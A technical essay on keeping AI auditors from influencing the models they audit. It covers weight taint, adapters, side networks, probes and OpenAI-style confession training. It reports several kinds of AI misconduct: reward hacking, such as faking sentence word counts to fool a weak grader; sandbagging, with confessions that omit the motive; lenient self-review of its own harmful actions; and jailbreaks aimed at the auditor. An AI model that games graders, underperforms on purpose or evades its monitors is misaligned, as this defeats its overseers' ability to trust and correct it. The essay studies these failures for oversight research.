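*Testing Components of the Attention Schema Theory in Artificial Neural Networks* (2024) explains the result the same way: simpler states are easier to predict, so a network trained to predict its own states learns simpler ones. *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?* (2026) accepts that self-prediction can alter a network, and changes the task. Its networks predict what would happen if someone intervened on their internal structure, instead of predicting their current activations. The original evidence comes from small classifiers, so it is a weak guide to how large the effect would be in a language model with billions of weights.

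### Why one update taints every later output

After the joint step in the worked example, only the shared weight and the audit head are tainted. No gradient from the audit loss passes through the policy head, so it stays clean until the next step.

At the next step w is 0.6, so the policy's answer is 0.6 and no longer matches its target of 1. The policy's own loss now has a nonzero gradient on the policy head, and the update moves the head from 1 to 1.024. That gradient depends on w, and w depends on the audit target, so the policy head is tainted too. From then on, every weight and every answer in the example carries the auditor's label.

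Undoing the damage also gets harder after the first step. After one step, if the software had kept the audit gradient, it could add 0.4 back to w and recover exactly 1. After two steps, w is about 0.446, and adding back both audit contributions gives 1.04. The extra 0.04 comes from the policy's own learning, which reacted to an error the auditor had caused.

If joint training continues, the answer falls to about 0.33 after six steps and then climbs back towards 1 as the audit head shrinks towards zero. The shared weight ends near 0.5 and the policy head near 2. Someone who compared only the final answers would not detect the auditor's influence. In this tiny model the two weights multiply, so the policy would also behave normally on every other input. But in a large network, weights that give the old answers on the training data may give different answers on other inputs.

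A language model uses most or all of its shared weights for every token. Once one audit gradient has changed those weights, a taint tracker must mark every later output, on every subject. The labels are correct, but they don't show whether the auditor changed an answer greatly or negligibly.

Researchers who label a model's input text have met the same problem. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) gives each response the combined labels of every message and tool description in the model's input, an approach it calls sound but possibly too conservative. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) attributes the difficulty to language models mixing all their inputs, and treats separating the flows inside a model as an open research problem.

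Software can reduce taint in text by working out which messages influenced a response, generating the response again from those messages alone, and giving it only their labels. The equivalent for weights is to restore a copy saved before the first audit update and retrain it without the auditor. This removes the taint, provided the decision to restore the copy did not depend on an audit verdict, but it may take a great deal of computing for a large model.

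A single update among millions may sometimes have almost no effect on an unrelated answer, but *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) shows that a whole course of narrow training changes a model's activations even on unrelated text. The researchers studied 33 models, each with one kind of narrow fine-tuning. They trained 20 of these to believe false facts, for instance about baking cakes, and took the rest from earlier studies. They compared each model's activations with those of the original model on the first five tokens of random web pages. When they added the average difference back into the fine-tuned model's activations, it wrote text resembling the fine-tuning data. An AI agent with these results identified the broad purpose of the training more than twice as well as agents that could only question the models.

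Mixing ordinary text into the fine-tuning data removed most of the readable trace. An auditor's loss may therefore leave a much weaker trace than the one in these models if it is only a small part of a varied training run. A taint label would be the same in both cases, so the difference has to be measured.

### Stopping, freezing and separating

Taint is hard to remove from shared weights, so the practical remedies prevent it from reaching them. A developer can put stop-gradients on everything the auditor reads, freeze the policy's weights while the auditor trains, or give the auditor its own weights. These options compare as follows after one step in the worked example.

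| Arrangement | Policy's w | Policy's answer | Audit head | Audit loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint training | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.58 |
| Stop-gradient on h | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.62 |
| Frozen policy weights | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 1.62 |
| Separate copy of w for the auditor | 1 | 1 | 1.8 | 0.58 |

The stop-gradient and frozen weights give the same numbers only because the policy has nothing to learn in this step. With a policy target of 2, the stop-gradient would let the policy's own loss raise w to 1.1, while freezing would hold it at 1. Stop-gradients therefore suit an auditor that trains alongside the policy, but they fail if even one path is missed, as with the prediction target above. Freezing is much easier to check, since anyone with the weight files from before and after the auditor's training can confirm that they match. However, the auditor can't train until the policy's training is finished,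 or at least paused.

With a separate copy, the auditor fits as well as it did under joint training, because its version of w can fall to 0.6 while the policy's stays at 1. This takes more memory and computation, since the auditor must now process the input itself. It also loses some of the benefit of sharing, because as the auditor's copy drifts, its activations become a less accurate record of what the policy computed.

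In *Beyond Data Filtering*, Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) wanted to confine a model's knowledge of a chosen subject to a small set of weights that developers could later delete. When training on text about that subject, they computed gradients for the whole model, then zeroed those of all weights outside the set. A stop-gradient acts on activations, so it also cuts off any weights further back that the loss would otherwise train. Masking the gradients of individual weights avoids this. An auditor could then have a few units in every layer, and its loss could train them all without updating the policy's weights between them.

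Shilov and colleagues found that their masks let less information into the other weights than an earlier method, which masked activation gradients and left some matrices open to updates. In their tests on models of 8 to 64 million weights, unlabelled text on the chosen subject leaked less as models grew. Their method slowed learning of general knowledge by 6% in a model of 254 million weights trained on Wikipedia.

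That leak would not occur with an auditor, because the training software can always identify the auditor's loss. But masking the updates would not be enough for strict noninterference. For unlabelled text, the method runs and trains both sets of weights together, so updates to the general weights depend on the values of the dedicated ones. Auditor units inside the shared layers would affect the policy's updates in the same way, and would also affect its answers, so the software would have to switch them off whenever the policy answers or trains.

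### Labels on data and on weights

Two groups have applied information-flow rules to whole machine-learning systems. They wanted a company to be able to train on its internal documents without employees extracting documents they are not allowed to read. The same structure applies to auditors if the audit data corresponds to the forbidden documents and the policy to the employee.

Wutschitz, Köpf and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Privacy in Machine Learning Pipelines from an Information Flow Control Perspective*, attach to each document the set of users who may read it. For a group of users U, let D_U be the documents that everyone in U may read. A system f that answers a query x satisfies noninterference if, for any two datasets D and D′ and any set S of possible outputs:

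D_U = D′_U implies Pr[f(x, D, U) ∈ S] = Pr[f(x, D′, U) ∈ S]

The condition is that changing documents the group can't read must not change the probability of any answer the group receives. The researchers point out that the same condition could protect integrity, which is what matters for auditors, if the labels described the origin and trustworthiness of data.

A single model fine-tuned on everything fails this test. Wutschitz and colleagues conclude that its answers can be attributed with certainty only to the entire dataset, so labels no longer distinguish one answer from another. Letting more people use such a model amounts to declassification. Training a separate model for each group of users passes the test, but the number of possible groups grows exponentially with the number of users.

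They favour leaving the sensitive documents out of the weights altogether. A model trained on public data retrieves permitted documents when a query arrives and reads them as part of its input. In a test with GPT-3, they measured how well different versions predicted the abstracts of scientific articles from the opening tenth, using perplexity (lower is better). On one collection, the public model scored 10.9 and a model fine-tuned on all the articles scored 10.6. Retrieval from the authors' other articles lowered the score to 9.7. The score fell to 7.8 when the model could also retrieve the body of the article whose abstract it was predicting, which is a much easier task.

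The equivalent for an auditor would be to store verdicts as labelled records outside the policy's weights. A record can then be withheld from any later run, which is easier than undoing a gradient step. This approach suits findings that someone may want to look up, but it doesn't help train an auditor to recognise misconduct in activations, which requires changing some weights.

### One expert for each domain

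Tiwari, Gururangan and colleagues (2024), in *Information Flow Control in Machine Learning through Modular Model Architecture*, looked for a way to store restricted data in a model's weights without training a separate model for each group of users. They divide the training data into security domains, such as one for each code repository, and give each user a list of permitted domains. Their security definition requires that if two datasets agree on a user's permitted domains, the models trained on them give that user the same probability for every output. This includes where the output ends, so the length of an answer can't leak restricted data either.

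The design uses a model trained on public data, whose weights stay fixed. For each domain, the researchers train one *expert*, a small set of added weights, on that domain's data alone. When a query arrives, a *gating* function picks the most relevant of the permitted experts, three by default, and the system combines their outputs. Covering 50 domains takes 50 experts, whereas training a separate model for every possible list of permissions would take about 10¹⁵ models.

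In tests with GPT-2 on comments from 50 Reddit forums, the modular system cut perplexity by about 38% compared with the public model when every domain was permitted. Ordinary fine-tuning on all the data cut it by 48%. With only one domain permitted, the modular system's improvement was 11.5%. On code from 79 repositories, using a different base model, full access gave an improvement of 44% to 62%, compared with roughly 75% for ordinary fine-tuning. With full access, the modular system therefore gave up some accuracy but kept most of the benefit of the restricted data.

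Running the three chosen experts in parallel on three processors adds at most 1.9% to the delay and 13% to the memory used on each processor, but the total computation is about three times that of one model. Merging the experts' weights before running them would avoid this extra computation, but it reduced the improvement on the Reddit data from 38% to 29%.

An auditor could be one such expert. The policy would run without it, and the auditor could use both the policy's weights and its own. No audit gradient would then reach a weight that the policy uses, and deleting the audit expert would leave the policy unchanged.

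Separate weights are not enough, however, because the system must still choose which experts run. Many existing systems learn this choice from all the training data, and Tiwari and colleagues reject that method because the choice can then leak information about forbidden domains. This is an implicit flow, since the forbidden expert's data affects which other experts run even though the forbidden expert never runs.

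One of their own designs seems to allow such a flow. The basic version compares the user's text with each permitted domain separately, which keeps forbidden data out of the choice of experts. A faster version first sorts similar domains into clusters and searches only the nearest cluster. It computes each cluster's centre from permitted domains alone, but it uses all the domains for the sorting. A change in a forbidden domain could therefore move a permitted one into a different cluster and change which experts answer. The researchers present both versions as satisfying noninterference, but the clustered version does not seem to under a strict reading of their definition.

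## An auditor in a switchable adapter

Split Personality Training puts the auditor in weights that the policy never uses, much like an expert that runs only after the policy has finished. Dietz and colleagues claim that this auditor "cannot, by construction, influence the main model's output". The claim holds for a single answer, but for anything longer it depends on more than the adapter. It also doesn't establish how accurate the auditor's information is about what the policy did.

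### How the method works

The policy answers the user with the adapter off. When the answer is complete, the software replaces the marker that ends the model's turn with a new special token, switches the adapter on and adds a short instruction to review the answer. The model with the adapter on then writes a review that ends in PASS or FAIL. Before the user's next turn, the software removes the special token and everything after it from the conversation.

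To train the adapter, the researchers needed examples of correct reviews. They had another model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, write tasks, each with two sets of instructions, one neutral and one that encouraged misconduct. For example, a task might be to give feedback on an essay, and the second set would include an instruction to avoid upsetting the user. Claude compared the policy's answers under both sets and wrote the reviews, so it had evidence that someone reading only one answer would lack. After filtering, the researchers had 28,321 examples on eleven topics, including sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and reward hacking.

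An earlier proposal that Dietz wrote alone had no adapter. One set of weights would produce both the answer and the review, with an option to block gradients from the review back to the answer. Even with this block, training on the review could influence the answers, because the review's own tokens also pass through the shared weights and its loss would change them. The proposal's claim that the block completely eliminates this risk is therefore wrong. An adapter over frozen weights solves this problem.

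### The premises behind "by construction"

The paper derives its guarantee from the fact that the adapter is off while the policy runs. A guarantee that covers whole conversations and the policy's later development needs five premises:

1. The base weights stay frozen while the adapter trains. This secures the condition for a training update. If it fails, the review's loss changes the weights that write the answers, as it does with confessions, and switching the adapter off no longer restores the original policy.
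2. The policy finishes its answer, with the adapter fully off, before the auditor starts. This secures the one-response condition, because attention only looks backwards and a later token cannot change an earlier one. If the auditor can interrupt or restart an answer, its verdict helps determine what the user receives. If the adapter is not fully off, perhaps because merging and unmerging it left rounding errors, it can affect the answer directly.
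3. The auditor does not overwrite the policy's cache. The conversational condition requires this because an auditor may compute new keys and values for the question and answer as well as for its review. If these replace the policy's own entries, the next answer depends on the adapter even though no word of the review remains.
4. The review never re-enters the policy's context. The conversational condition needs this too. Cutting the review from the transcript blocks the obvious route, but an AI agent might still find it in a log file or a code comment.
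5. Nobody uses the verdict in training. This secures the condition for development as a whole. If it fails, the verdicts affect the policy's final weights even if the other four premises hold.

Anyone with the weight files can check that the base weights stayed frozen. The order of events, the cache and the context depend on the software that runs the model, so a developer has to check them for each deployment. No adapter design can stop a developer from training on a verdict. Dietz and colleagues strip the review from the conversation and do not train the policy on verdicts in their experiments. Their claim is therefore reasonable for the system they describe, but it may not hold for a company that adopts the same adapter.

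### Reading the policy's states or recomputing them

Dietz and colleagues built two versions of the auditor. In the *unmasked* version, the adapter is on for every token the auditor processes, including the question and answer. The software has to process the whole conversation again, and the activations differ from those the policy had when it wrote the answer. In the *masked* version, the adapter takes effect only from the special token onwards, so the auditor reads the keys and values that the policy stored.

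Suppose the special token is at position s. If xᵢ is the input to an attention layer at token i, W is the policy's key matrix and Δ is the adapter's change to it, the masked version computes each key as follows:

kᵢ = xᵢW for i < s

kᵢ = xᵢ(W + Δ) for i ≥ s

Queries and values work the same way. Greenewald, Lastras and colleagues had already introduced this kind of adapter at IBM to save computing time, in *Activated LoRA* (2025). They proved that every internal state before position s is identical to the base model's. In the first layer, the earlier tokens have the same inputs and weights as in the base model and attend only to one another, so their outputs are the same. Those outputs are the inputs to the next layer, so the same argument applies to every later layer.

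The unmasked auditor receives only the text from the policy's run. It shares the policy's weights, but it could run on a different machine with its own cache, which makes the third premise easy to satisfy. The masked auditor has access to the real states, but it has to share or copy the policy's cache.

### Results on a model trained to conceal

The main test used a replica of a model that Anthropic had built to challenge auditors. It is a version of Llama-3.3-70B that exploits fictional flaws in a reward model, the component that scores answers during training. One such flaw is a preference for answers that give countries' populations in parentheses. Training also taught the Llama model to deny this behaviour. Half the answers in the test exploited one of the flaws, and the researchers called these answers poisoned.

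| Auditor | Source of the answers in its training data | Poisoned answers flagged | Clean answers passed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test model without an adapter | – | 0.0% | 100.0% | 50.0% |
| Ordinary Llama-3.3-70B without an adapter | – | 46.1% | 98.3% | 72.2% |
| Unmasked adapter | Ordinary model | 96.6% | 95.3% | 96.0% |
| Unmasked adapter | Test model | 96.3% | 95.6% | 96.0% |
| Masked adapter | Ordinary model | 78.0% | 91.5% | 84.8% |
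| Masked adapter | Test model | 96.6% | 78.0% | 87.3% |

All four adapters ran on the test model. When the training answers came from the test model itself, the researchers left out every topic related to reward hacking. The 96.0% in that row is therefore evidence that the auditor can detect a kind of misconduct it wasn't trained on.

The accuracy loss from masking is less certain than it appears in the table. Dietz and colleagues trained each configuration only once and reported the best result from two to four different review instructions. For adapters trained on the test model's answers, the choice of instruction alone changed accuracy by up to 9 percentage points, about as much as masking did. One of the two masked adapters missed 22% of the poisoned answers, while the other wrongly flagged 22% of the clean ones, so part of the loss may come from each adapter's threshold between PASS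 and FAIL.

There is still a good reason to expect masking to make an auditor's task harder. Attention compares a query q with a key k by taking their product. If the adapter changes both slightly, the result is:

(q + δq)·(k + δk) = q·k + δq·k + q·δk + δq·δk

With the mask, δk is zero for every token of the answer, so only the δq·k term remains. The auditor can learn to look for different things in the policy's states, but it can't change the states to make those things easier to find. Greenewald and colleagues give a similar explanation for why masked adapters sometimes need a higher rank, and so more added weights.

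Their own results suggest that the average loss in performance from masking can be small. They compared masked and ordinary adapters on seven tasks with four models, tuning the rank and learning rate for each. Ordinary adapters scored 0.6 percentage points higher on average, and the median difference was zero, although individual results varied widely. Accuracy at detecting jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into ignoring its rules) was 92.5% with the mask and 94.3% without it. More careful tuning might therefore close much of the gap in Split Personality Training.

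The more accurate auditor used recomputed states that the policy never had. If the auditor worked mainly by inspecting what happened inside the policy, access to the exact states should have been an advantage. High accuracy on this benchmark is therefore poor evidence that a review is faithful to the policy's real states. It isn't evidence against faithfulness either, because a small adapter may leave the recomputed states close to the originals, and the paper does not report how close they were.

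### Which parts of the method matter

A member of the original team later tested the components separately in *Ablating Split Personality Training*. The first experiment replaced the special token and mentions of a new personality with an ordinary follow-up question from the user. Adapters trained either way scored above 92% with all six prompts, while an untrained model scored between 55% and 77%. On held-out examples from the training topics, the follow-up-question version reached 95.2% after one and a half passes through the data, while the original reached 92.9% after four.

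The written review was unnecessary for detection. An adapter trained to output only PASS or FAIL scored within 0.1 percentage points of the original on the Anthropic benchmark. A review may still help a person decide what to do about a FAIL, and Dietz and colleagues consider the reviews more reliable than the verdicts. In some cases, the auditor described the reward hack accurately, argued that it was legitimate and returned a PASS.

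The most important experiment put the adapter on an ordinary Llama model that had never learned the fictional reward hacks. This auditor had no hidden knowledge of them to reveal, yet it reached the same maximum performance on held-out examples and flagged poisoned answers about as often. Its accuracy on clean answers varied more.

The 72.2% baseline came from an ordinary Llama model with no audit training, so the original comparison could not separate the effect of training from that of access to the test model's weights. The follow-up suggests that training accounts for most of the increase to 96.0%. On this benchmark, an outside reviewer with suitable training seems to do about as well as a self-auditor, and its separate weights make one-way flow much easier to guarantee.

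The test model's weights did contribute some information. Its reviews mentioned "reward" 10.8% of the time, compared with 0.5% for the ordinary model, and some cited a fictional Oxford study from its training. When Dietz and colleagues switched the adapter on in an empty conversation and asked about hidden biases, the model often listed specific reward hacks it had learned. It had no answer to read, so this information must have come from the weights. But knowing in general what training taught a model is different from having evidence about why it gave a particular answer.

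Dietz and colleagues tried to estimate how much the auditor relies on knowledge of the policy's own reasoning. They paired answers with the wrong instructions, so that an auditor that relied on the instructions would make more mistakes. A Gemma model trained to review its own answers lost 9.2 percentage points of accuracy on these mismatched pairs. The same model trained to review Qwen's answers lost 4.5 points, and it could not have had access to Qwen's reasoning. Dietz and colleagues attribute the 4.7-point difference to self-knowledge. The effect seems modest, and the estimate is rough because it assumes that relying on the instructions reduces accuracy equally in both datasets, even though different models wrote the answers.

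### Adapters that reuse the policy's cache

Whether an auditor can corrupt the policy's cache depends on how the serving software labels what it stores. vLLM, a widely used program for running language models, divides the cache into blocks and identifies each by a hash, a short code calculated from the block's tokens, the previous block's hash and extra details such as the adapter's ID. A block that an ordinary adapter computed therefore can't match a request from the base model, even if the text is the same.

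That isolation is wasteful for masked adapters, because their states before the switch-on point are identical to the base model's. *Efficient Multi-Adapter LLM Serving via Cross-Model KV-Cache Reuse with Activated LoRA* (Li, Greenewald and colleagues, 2025) changed vLLM to leave the adapter's ID out of the hash for blocks before that point. This made an adapter's response up to 58 times faster. Reuse works in both directions, so the policy may also use blocks that vLLM computed for a request to the auditor.

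The policy's protection now depends on the mask instead of the adapter ID. For each token, the software computes a layer's output with and without the adapter, and the mask selects which one to use. If the mask switched the adapter on one token too early, altered states could end up in a block that the policy later reads. The third premise would then be false, even though the transcript would look normal.

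Developers can directly test whether an adapter changes the stored state that the base model reads. In *Glance*, Metinov and Arziev (2026) built an adapter that scores search results, after which the base model answers from the same cache. They compared all 48 arrays of stored state in a model with 0.8 billion weights to those of the base model. The largest difference was exactly zero with the mask and 8.18 without it. They also switched an unmasked adapter on and off 20 times in a model with 9 billion weights, and the base model gave the same answer every time. Masking barely affected search ranking quality. The masked adapter scored 0.740 and 0.351 on two collections, compared with 0.744 and 0.351 for a matched unmasked adapter.

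Such a test has to run the software the way users will. *Shared-Prefix KV Reuse Across Standard LoRA Adapters* (2026) describes a similar check that could not establish whether the cached and uncached versions matched, because it processed the text in a single pass and never triggered the switch that happens during generation.

### Side networks

A *side network* is a separate network that takes the policy's activations as input but has its own weights and its own activations. If h is the policy's state at one layer and z is the side network's, the next layer computes:

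h′ = f(h)

z′ = g(h, z)

An adapter keeps the flow one-way only if the software switches it off at the right times, but a side network can run alongside the policy because its state never appears in the policy's equation. The side network could follow an answer token by token without changing it, as long as its verdict could not stop the answer.

A probe is the simplest side network. Dietz and colleagues compared probes with their adapter on Qwen3-14B. On topics in the training data, the probes reached 88.2% accuracy and the adapter 93.9%. On new topics, the probes reached 81.0% and the adapter 90.6%. A larger side network might do better, but it would have to learn the policy's internal format from scratch, while an adapter starts with weights that already use it.

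When Dietz published the original proposal, one commenter argued that a separate model would be simpler and less likely to collude with the policy, and that giving it access to the policy's activations would not be hard. The reply was that a separate auditor would fall behind as the policy became more capable. The commenter then suggested fine-tuning a new auditor from the policy after each update, which is close to what an adapter does.

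Dietz and colleagues have also proposed, but not tested, a hybrid of the two designs. It would reserve a small fraction of units in every layer for the auditor and keep them inactive whenever the policy runs or trains. During a review, these units could process the question and answer with the adapter on, while the policy's units reproduced their original states. The auditor could then read the exact states and process them in its own way. Because language models rescale each token's activations according to their overall size, the reserved units would have to be excluded from that calculation. Otherwise, they would alter the states that the auditor is supposed to read.

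Freezing the audited model keeps it separate from the auditor and may also make the auditor's reports more accurate. Kutsyk and Zieliński found that their reporting adapter stopped working if they let the audited model's fine-tuned weights change while the adapter trained.

### Does sharing weights give special access?

A model has *privileged access* to its own states if it can learn about them in a way an outside observer cannot. A self-auditor without privileged access may be imitating an outside reviewer. Training could easily encourage this, because the adapter learns to reproduce an outside model's reviews.

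*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI* (2025) tested for privileged access using *temperature*, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its tokens. Models wrote a sentence and judged whether their temperature had been high or low. Other models made the same judgement from the prompt and the sentence alone. According to *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026), the models that wrote the sentences were no more accurate than the other models, which suggests that both relied on clues in the text.

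A model can appear to have privileged access to its internal states even when the correct answer can be predicted from the input alone. *Can LLMs Introspect?* re-examined an experiment in which prompts contradicted facts that a model knew, for example by claiming that the capital of France is Rome. Researchers had used the model's activations to measure how strongly it held each belief, sorted the measurements into three groups and asked the model to predict the group. Llama 3 70B was right 46% and 54% of the time on two versions of the task. A simple classifier that received only the initial representations of the two names, such as "France" and "Rome", was right 50% and 55% of the time. Gemma 3 27B scored 48% and 42%, and the classifier scored 57% and 50%.

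The best evidence for privileged access comes from models fine-tuned to predict their own behaviour, which outperform other models trained to predict it. But models are generally better at predicting models that resemble them, and *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) cites work that found no further advantage for self-prediction after controlling for this similarity. The paper still considers self-prediction a form of privileged access, because a model can draw on its own learned concepts, but does not treat it as proof that the model is aware of its own processing. This again suggests that weights similar to the policy's may be enough for an auditor.

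### Shared errors and leniency

An auditor built on the policy's weights starts with the same knowledge and gaps as the policy. Dietz and colleagues found that their auditor generalised well to most new topics but was very bad at detecting made-up statistics unless its training included them. They suggest that a model may invent a figure without internally representing it as false. If so, the policy's states contain nothing for an auditor to find.

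The auditor also reads the prompts that misled the policy. None of 30 attempts to jailbreak only the policy led the auditor to approve a harmful answer. When an automated attacker targeted the review itself, it succeeded after about four attempts on average. Adding the sentence "I notice I am being jailbroken" to the review instruction protected Qwen3-32B against 50 further attempts, but similar additions did not help Gemma-3-27B. One-way flow does not prevent these attacks, because it lets information pass from the policy's side to the auditor.

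A review that follows the answer in the same conversation may also be too lenient. In the patch-rating test by Khullar and colleagues, the AUROC was 0.89 when the model wrote and rated a patch in the same turn. Rating the patch in a separate turn, which is closer to how an adapter works, raised the AUROC only to 0.92, compared with 0.99 in a fresh conversation. The inflated ratings went mainly to broken patches. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated leaks of confidential documents 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but rated the same leaks 0 when the conversation presented them as its own actions. Longer reasoning did not reliably reduce the leniency.

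Developers could easily overlook this bias. When another model had written the patches, the AUROC stayed at 0.99 in both formats, so testing an auditor on such patches would make it seem better than it is. Khullar and colleagues recommend moving the work into a new conversation before judging it, and they warn against saving money by asking follow-up questions that share the policy's cache.

The models in those experiments had no special audit training, and such training might remove the bias. The test model in Split Personality Training flagged none of its poisoned answers without the adapter and over 96% with the best adapters. But Dietz and colleagues do not report how the same auditor performs in a fresh conversation, so it is unclear how much leniency remains. An unmasked auditor could follow the advice and review a copy of the answer in a new conversation. A masked auditor has no easy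 way to avoid the bias, because it reads the policy's real cached states, which come from the original conversation, where the answer is the model's own turn.

### When the policy changes

The auditor still has to adapt to the policy, even though one-way flow prevents the reverse. If developers retrain the policy and its weights change from W to W′, applying the old adapter gives W′ + BA, which nobody has trained or tested.

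Most of the evidence on how quickly auditors go out of date comes from probes. Duan (2026), in *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, trained probes for four safety-related tasks on two models, froze the probes and updated the models in twelve ways. After fine-tuning, between 43% and 54% of the probes lost at least 0.05 of AUROC, depending on the method. After quantization, which stores a model's numbers less precisely to save memory, only 1% to 3% did. Probes for personal information were the most fragile. They had large drops in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for probes that distinguished requests a model should refuse from harmless ones that resemble them.

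The information was usually still in the activations, but in a different form. Probes retrained on the updated models recovered most of the lost accuracy. Realigning the new activations with the old ones, which needed no labelled examples, repaired all 111 outdated probes that Duan selected. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) tried to prevent the problem with probes that describe an activation by its similarity to a fixed set of reference examples. On Qwen2.5-3B, ordinary probes lost about 8 to 10 points of AUROC (on a scale of 100) after fine-tuning on refusals, while the new probes lost fewer than 5 on average.

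Adapters may be less fragile than probes because they work together with the updated weights instead of reading activations along one fixed direction. But *Introspection Adapters* reports uneven results on new fine-tuned models, so an old adapter may stop working after a policy update. Developers can retrain the auditor after every update without breaking one-way flow, and this may not take much training. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained each of their adapters for at most 200 steps.

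## Self-reports trained into the same weights

A self-report trained into a model's own weights can't be switched off the way an adapter can. In late 2025, Manas Joglekar, Jeremy Chen, Gabriel Wu and colleagues at OpenAI trained a model to write confessions about its own answers, using the same weights that write the answers. Dietz and colleagues point out that this training could in theory make the model worse at its ordinary tasks. OpenAI guards against this with a rule about rewards, which blocks one way the confession could affect the answer but leaves another open.

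### How OpenAI rewards a confession

After the model finishes an answer, a system message (an instruction from the developer, not the user) prompts it to write a report on that answer. In the report, the model lists every instruction and objective the answer should have met, including unstated ones, and assesses whether the answer met each of them. It also lists any uncertainties and difficult judgement calls. During training, a separate reward model scores the report for completeness and accuracy, which it can do without being told in advance whether the answer complied.

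The answer earns a separate reward for qualities such as correctness, style and safety. OpenAI states that confession rewards apply only to the confession and "never influence the reward for the main answer". A model that rigs a test can therefore keep the reward for passing it and earn another for admitting what it did. *Why We Are Excited About Confessions* (Barak, Wu and colleagues, 2026) compares this to an anonymous tip line on which wrongdoers can report themselves and keep the proceeds.

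Training software must also decide which tokens each reward makes more likely. Let R_y be the reward for the answer and R_c the reward for the confession. Let g_y and g_c be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the answer and the confession, which are the directions in which the weights must move to make each text more likely. Read literally, OpenAI's description gives this update:

Δθ = η(R_y g_y + R_c g_c)

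If the software instead added the two rewards and credited the sum to everything the model wrote, the update would also contain R_c g_y and R_y g_c. The first term would reinforce answers that led to good confessions. Since a blatant error may be easier to report accurately than a subtle one, the model might learn to make blatant errors.

*Teaching Models to Tell the Truth*, the education company DeepLearning.AI's summary of the research, adds that the researchers sometimes rewarded the answer and sometimes the confession. That alone would not remove the R_c g_y term, because the answer is part of the same conversation and the software could still apply the confession's reward to it. The term disappears only if the software applies that reward to the confession's tokens alone, which is the natural reading of OpenAI's statement.

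### What the confessions revealed

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way and tested it on tasks designed to provoke misbehaviour, such as reward hacking and making up facts. On average, the model broke an instruction and failed to confess in 4.4% of cases. This figure includes cases in which the model behaved well, so a model that misbehaved 10% of the time and confessed to half of it would score 5%. The share of misbehaviour that the model confessed to is a more direct measure, and according to the DeepLearning.AI summary, it was at least half in 11 of 12 evaluations. OpenAI reports that almost all the missed cases came from genuine confusion, for example over ambiguous instructions.

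In another experiment, the researchers deliberately used a weaker model as the grader, one that was bad at counting. The model being trained had to write a text whose sentences alternated between 12 and 18 words. It learned to put the required number in brackets after a sentence, whatever the sentence's real length, and the grader became worse at recognising answers that broke the rule. The same grader also scored the model's confessions, yet these became more accurate, and by the end of training the model was admitting nearly all of its failures.

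Barak and colleagues explain this by comparing how hard it is to be honest and to deceive. In their example, a model has a 10% chance of solving a coding problem properly and a 50% chance of fooling the grader, so cheating earns more reward. In its confession, the model can simply show how it cheated. If the grader accepts this more than half the time, honesty earns more reward than trying to fool the grader again. The argument works only when the model can detect its own cheating and the grader can check the admission.

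The experiment is good evidence about the accuracy of confessions but weaker evidence about their influence on the answers. The answers kept getting worse by the true measure, so any honesty that carried over from the confessions was too weak to stop the cheating. The team did not repeat this training without confessions, so it is unclear whether the model would then have cheated more or less.

Barak and colleagues later compared confessions before and after a newer version of the training. On most tests, training made the model more likely to name a specific objective that it had failed by misbehaving. The exception was a test for *sandbagging* (deliberately doing badly), in which the model was told that developers would not deploy it if it scored above 50%. On this test, the trained model's confessions seemed to get worse. The researchers read the failed cases and found that most were borderline,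 because the model admitted submitting wrong answers but did not say that it had done so to stay below the threshold.

This explanation makes the result less alarming, but still concerning. The model's confession described what it had done but not why, and the motive is what makes sandbagging worrying. A grader can check an admission of wrong answers against the answers themselves, but has much less evidence for checking a motive. Training on honesty may therefore improve the easily verified parts of a confession more than the rest.

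### From a confession to an answer

The term R_c g_c changes weights that also write answers. Consider any answer y′ to any prompt x′, and let g_y′ be the gradient of its log-probability. The update moves the weights by ηR_c g_c. For a small step, the resulting change in the answer's log-probability is approximately:

Δ log π(y′ | x′) ≈ ηR_c (g_c · g_y′)

Here π is the probability the model gives to the answer, and the dot is the *inner product*, which multiplies the two gradients weight by weight and adds the results. *Estimating Training Data Influence by Tracing Gradient Descent* (Garima, Liu and colleagues, 2020) used the same kind of approximation to work out which training examples had influenced a model's prediction. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (Nguyen, La and colleagues, 2025) proves a version for reinforcement learning that replaces the raw reward with the *advantage*, which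 is how much better a response scored than the average response to the same prompt. The error in the approximation shrinks with the square of the learning rate.

Suppose a model has only two weights and the confession's gradient is (3, 4). With a learning rate of 0.01 and a reward of 1, the update has these effects on three answers that each started with a probability of 20%:

| Gradient of the answer | Inner product with (3, 4) | Change in log-probability | New probability |
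|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 10 | +0.1 | 22.1% |
| (4, −3) | 0 | 0 | 20% |
| (−2, −1) | −10 | −0.1 | 18.1% |

Nobody graded these answers, but two of them changed because the model wrote a good confession about something else. The formula gives no change only when the gradients are *orthogonal*, meaning that their inner product is zero. Even then, the answer may change slightly. For example, if its log-probability is at a peak along the direction of the update, the inner product is zero but any actual step lowers the log-probability. Most training software also rescales the step for each weight, which changes the inner product but doesn't generally make it zero.

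Confessions fail the condition for a training update, but a developer might accept a weaker one that lets the weights change as long as the answers do not. This would require the confession's gradient, g_c, to be orthogonal to the gradient of every answer to every prompt, which is implausible for a useful confession. A user who asks "Did you follow all my instructions?" puts the model in nearly the same situation as a request to confess, so an honest reply should have a gradient close to g_c. Its inner product with g_c would then be close to the squared length of g_c, which is positive, so the two gradients would not be orthogonal. Training that makes confessions more honest should therefore also change some ordinary answers, at least to questions like this one.

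A stop-gradient between the confession and the answer's cached activations would not solve the problem, for the same reason as in Dietz's original proposal.

### How large the influence might be

Nguyen and colleagues describe an ideal case in which training on one problem never affects any other, and they conclude that it rarely holds for language models because all examples share the same weights. They trained three models on about 40,000 mathematics problems and tracked how each update changed the probability of solutions outside the current batch. These side effects grew during training, and the updates increasingly lowered the probability of correct solutions to other problems. Average accuracy still rose, but after about 300 training steps the share of problems solved within 256 attempts fell below the original model's.

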